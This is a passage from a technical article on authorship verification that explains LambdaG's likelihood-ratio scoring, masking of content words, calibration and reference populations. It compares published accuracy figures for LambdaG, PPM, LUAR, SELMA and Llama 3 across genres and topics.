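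Few sequences of ten tokens occur twice, so the model falls back on shorter ones using Kneser–Ney smoothing. This method subtracts 0.75 from the count of every observed sequence and gives the freed probability to predictions from shorter contexts. The compression program PPMd does something similar with its escape symbol, but subtracts 0.5.

For comparison, LambdaG draws 100 random samples of sentences from a reference corpus of other writers and fits a model to each. If Q_A is the candidate's model and Q₁ to Q_r are the r reference models, the score for the questioned document is

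λ = Σᵢ (1/r) Σⱼ log₂ [Q_A(xᵢ | preceding tokens) / Q_j(xᵢ | preceding tokens)]

The inner sum runs over the reference models and the outer sum over the tokens of the document. We can check the formula on "and, and, while", with writers B and C as the reference population. The sequence takes 4 bits under A's model, 5 under B's and 4.75 under C's. It therefore takes 1 bit less under A's model than under B's and 0.75 less than under C's, and λ is the average of these differences, 0.88 bits.

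Each reference sample has as many sentences as the candidate's known writings, so no model gains an advantage from a larger sample. Because the score is a sum over tokens, an analyst can highlight the phrases that contributed most to it.

### How discarding words can help

LambdaG is a very poor model of ordinary text, because it can't tell "whale" from "teapot". We can see what it gives up by splitting a text x into its masked version s and the content words that fill the gaps. The masked version follows from the text, so by the chain rule the code length splits exactly:

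L(x) = L(s) + L(x | s)

The log-likelihood ratio splits in the same way, into evidence from grammar and evidence from content words. LambdaG keeps only the evidence from grammar. This can improve on the full likelihood ratio when the models are fitted, because the evidence from content words then depends on which topics the known writings happen to cover. It could never do so with the true distributions. The invented figures below are bits of evidence for A over B from a document by A.

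| Topic of the questioned document | Grammar | Content words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in A's known writings | +50 | +200 | +250 |
| Same as in B's known writings | +50 | −200 | −150 |

If the investigator uses all the words, they attribute the second document to B. If they discard the content words, they attribute both documents to A, although the evidence for the first is weaker. Discarding content words helps only if topics change often enough, or the models handle rare words badly enough, to outweigh the loss of evidence.

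Nini and colleagues tested this by running LambdaG with and without the masking step. Accuracy was modestly higher with masking in all their corpora. This is the study's most direct evidence that a model can attribute better when it ignores part of the text, because the rest of the method stayed the same. But n-gram models are especially bad at estimating the probability of rare words from a small sample, and a large language model might make better use of those words.

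Miralles-González and colleagues address the same problem with neutral rewrites. These keep the content words but make them easy to predict for every candidate, so those words provide less evidence. The author's choice between two synonyms can still count, whereas LambdaG usually replaces both with the same label.

### LambdaG against other methods

The study covers 12 corpora, including chat logs, emails, academic papers, reviews and news, and the table shows seven of them. In each test, a method classified two sets of writing as being by the same author or by different authors. Half of the pairs had the same author. LambdaG was the most accurate method on seven of the 12 corpora and second on four. The logistic regression method uses differences in the frequencies of many features and, like the PPM method, used masked text.

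| Corpus | LambdaG | PPM | Logistic regression | LUAR, masked text | LUAR, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts with a change of topic | 87.3% | 56.1% | 93.9% | 68.0% | 61.4% |
| Emails | 90.6% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% | 71.9% |
| Chat logs | 95.5% | 90.1% | 87.8% | 89.4% | 95.2% |
| Academic papers | 78.2% | 75.0% | 71.4% | 59.3% | 70.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 92.1% | 80.1% | 90.1% | 82.9% | 87.6% |
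| Film reviews | 79.6% | 73.0% | 61.8% | 77.1% | 82.7% |
| News | 70.5% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 81.2% |

LUAR is a pretrained neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author get similar lists. On the news corpus, it was 23 points more accurate with the original text than with masked text, so it relied heavily on content words. On the forum posts, where the topic changed between the known and questioned writings, content words made it less accurate, and LambdaG beat it by 26 points.

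The Reddit tests of Miralles-González and colleagues show a similar pattern. On the 2023 test without topic control, one version of LUAR had an F1 of 80.8 and their best method had 77.8. With the strictest topic control, LUAR fell to 62.3 and their method to 68.3.

Logistic regression, a discriminative method, was 6.6 points more accurate than LambdaG on the forum posts. Its advantage did not carry over to other kinds of writing, and it was close to chance on two of the review corpora.

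Stafford (2026) announced the results for the University of Manchester in *Back-to-basics approach can match or outperform AI in language analysis*. The title is fair if "AI" means the neural methods in the study, but none of these was a large language model that assigns probabilities to text. LUAR does not calculate a likelihood, so outperforming it does not show that a worse text model beats a better one. PPM does provide code lengths, and LambdaG beat it on every corpus. Both methods used masked text, so part of LambdaG's lead may come from its reference population. LambdaG was less accurate with one reference model than with 100, though about 30 were usually enough.

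### Measuring the gain in bits

The study also uses C_llr to measure how much information LambdaG's scores provide, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone. C_llr is the average surprisal of the right answer when "same author" and "different author" are equally likely beforehand. Someone who always assigns each answer a probability of 1/2 has a C_llr of 1 bit. The gain from reading the texts is therefore 1 − C_llr, the verification counterpart of the gain from knowing the author.

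After calibration, LambdaG's gain was 0.75 bits per decision on chat logs, 0.50 on the forum posts and 0.19 on news, out of a possible 1 bit. Before calibration, the gain was negative on every corpus, and it was −17 bits on academic papers. The raw scores were far too extreme to read as odds. Barlow and colleagues' corrections address this problem.

Calibration did not always carry over to new texts. On academic papers, LambdaG was right 78 per cent of the time, but its calibrated gain was only 0.12 bits. The best possible calibration of the same scores would have given 0.36 bits.

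### Choosing the reference population

A reference population should show how other people would write the kind of document in question. If the candidate's known writings and the questioned document are chat messages but the reference texts are academic prose, almost any chat message will look like the candidate's, because the score reflects differences between chat and academic prose as well as between people.

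Nini and colleagues used each of the 12 corpora as the reference for every other. Replacing one set of reviews with another made little difference, but using academic papers as the reference for chat logs lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Academic papers and news were generally the worst reference corpora, probably because they are more formal than the rest.

After calibration, C_llr did not exceed 1 even for the worst combinations, so on average the scores were at worst uninformative rather than misleading. But the researchers calibrated the scores on training pairs with known answers. In a real case with few comparable documents, an investigator might not be able to detect or correct a badly chosen population.

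A suitable population also doesn't solve the problem when the known and questioned writings differ in genre. Nini (2023), in *A Theory of Linguistic Individuality for Authorship Analysis*, points out that function words can vary more between genres than between authors. Masking content words therefore removes much of the topic but leaves genre largely intact. According to Nini, researchers have tested thousands of features without finding one that stays constant for each author across time and genre.

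### From articles to tweets

*CROSSNEWS* (Ma, Le and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of genre with news articles and tweets by the same 500 journalists, who wrote for the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and the *Times of India*. In each attribution test, a method had 30 known documents per journalist and had to identify who wrote new documents. Guessing would be right 0.2 per cent of the time.

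| Known writings | Questioned documents | PPM | N-gram classifier | LUAR | SELMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Articles | 50.8% | 61.4% | 28.3% | 56.9% |
| Tweets | Articles | 7.6% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 20.1% |
| Tweets | Tweets | 32.0% | 24.4% | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Articles | Tweets | 7.0% | 8.1% | 7.5% | 18.4% |

PPM is the likelihood method here, since it chooses the journalist whose model gives the lowest cross-entropy. Its accuracy falls from 50.8 per cent on articles to 7.0 per cent when it attributes tweets using known articles. Part of that drop occurs because tweets are short. The last two rows remove this effect, because the questioned documents are tweets in both. PPM attributed 32.0 per cent of these tweets correctly when the known documents were also tweets, and 7.0 per cent when they were articles, although articles provide much more text per document.

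The formula for the margin helps explain the loss. A model trained on A's articles fits A's tweets badly, and so does every rival's model. The method then depends on a small difference between two large misfits, and the model of the journalist who writes the most informal articles may fit best, whoever wrote the tweet. PPM still did better than chance. Its median rank for the true author of a tweet was 89th, compared with about 250th for guessing.

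The n-gram classifier has a similar weakness. Ma and colleagues examined the features it used to determine whether two texts had the same author. These included the words "said" and "trump" for articles, and the symbols #, @ and ! for tweets. Such habits may distinguish journalists within one genre, but a writer's use of hashtags in tweets doesn't help identify their articles if those contain no hashtags.

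SELMA, Ma and colleagues' own method, was the most accurate whenever the genre changed. It uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, further trained to represent texts as lists of numbers, and chooses the journalist whose known texts have the most similar representation. This suggests that large models can recognise some writing habits that persist across genres. But SELMA doesn't calculate the probability of the text, so its success is not evidence for better likelihoods.

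The largest model was not always the best. Ma and colleagues also asked Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters whether an article and a tweet had the same author. Depending on the prompt, it was right in 49 to 64 per cent of cases, while SELMA reached 78.5 per cent with a tenth as many parameters. Here, how the model was used mattered more than its size. The comparison did not include LambdaG or the neutral-rewrite method.

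### When every text has the same topic

Ma and colleagues also tested attribution when topic can't separate the authors. They compared 75 randomly chosen journalists writing on all topics with 75 who wrote mainly about global politics. In the full collection, nearly 98 per cent of the journalists wrote mainly on one topic, so a method that recognised a journalist's usual subject would have a considerable advantage. This may also be why LUAR did so much better on LambdaG's news corpus when its input included the content words.

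Removing differences in topic lowered verification accuracy for almost every method. On tweets, PPM's accuracy fell from 70 to 58 per cent, while Llama 3 70B's, with its best prompt, fell from 85 to 66 per cent. The much stronger language model therefore depended on topic at least as much as PPM did.

PPM's accuracy in attributing articles instead rose from 39 to 46 per cent, and the n-gram classifier's rose from 46 to 66 per cent. Ma and colleagues suggest that a narrower vocabulary made each journalist's characteristic phrases easier to detect. But the two groups contained different journalists, so those writing about politics may simply have been easier to tell apart.

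SELMA's accuracy fell from 64 to 52 per cent in the same test. It was the best method on mixed topics, but the n-gram classifier beat it by 14 points on politics alone. On tweets, which are shorter and so reveal less about their subject, SELMA lost less than 3 points.
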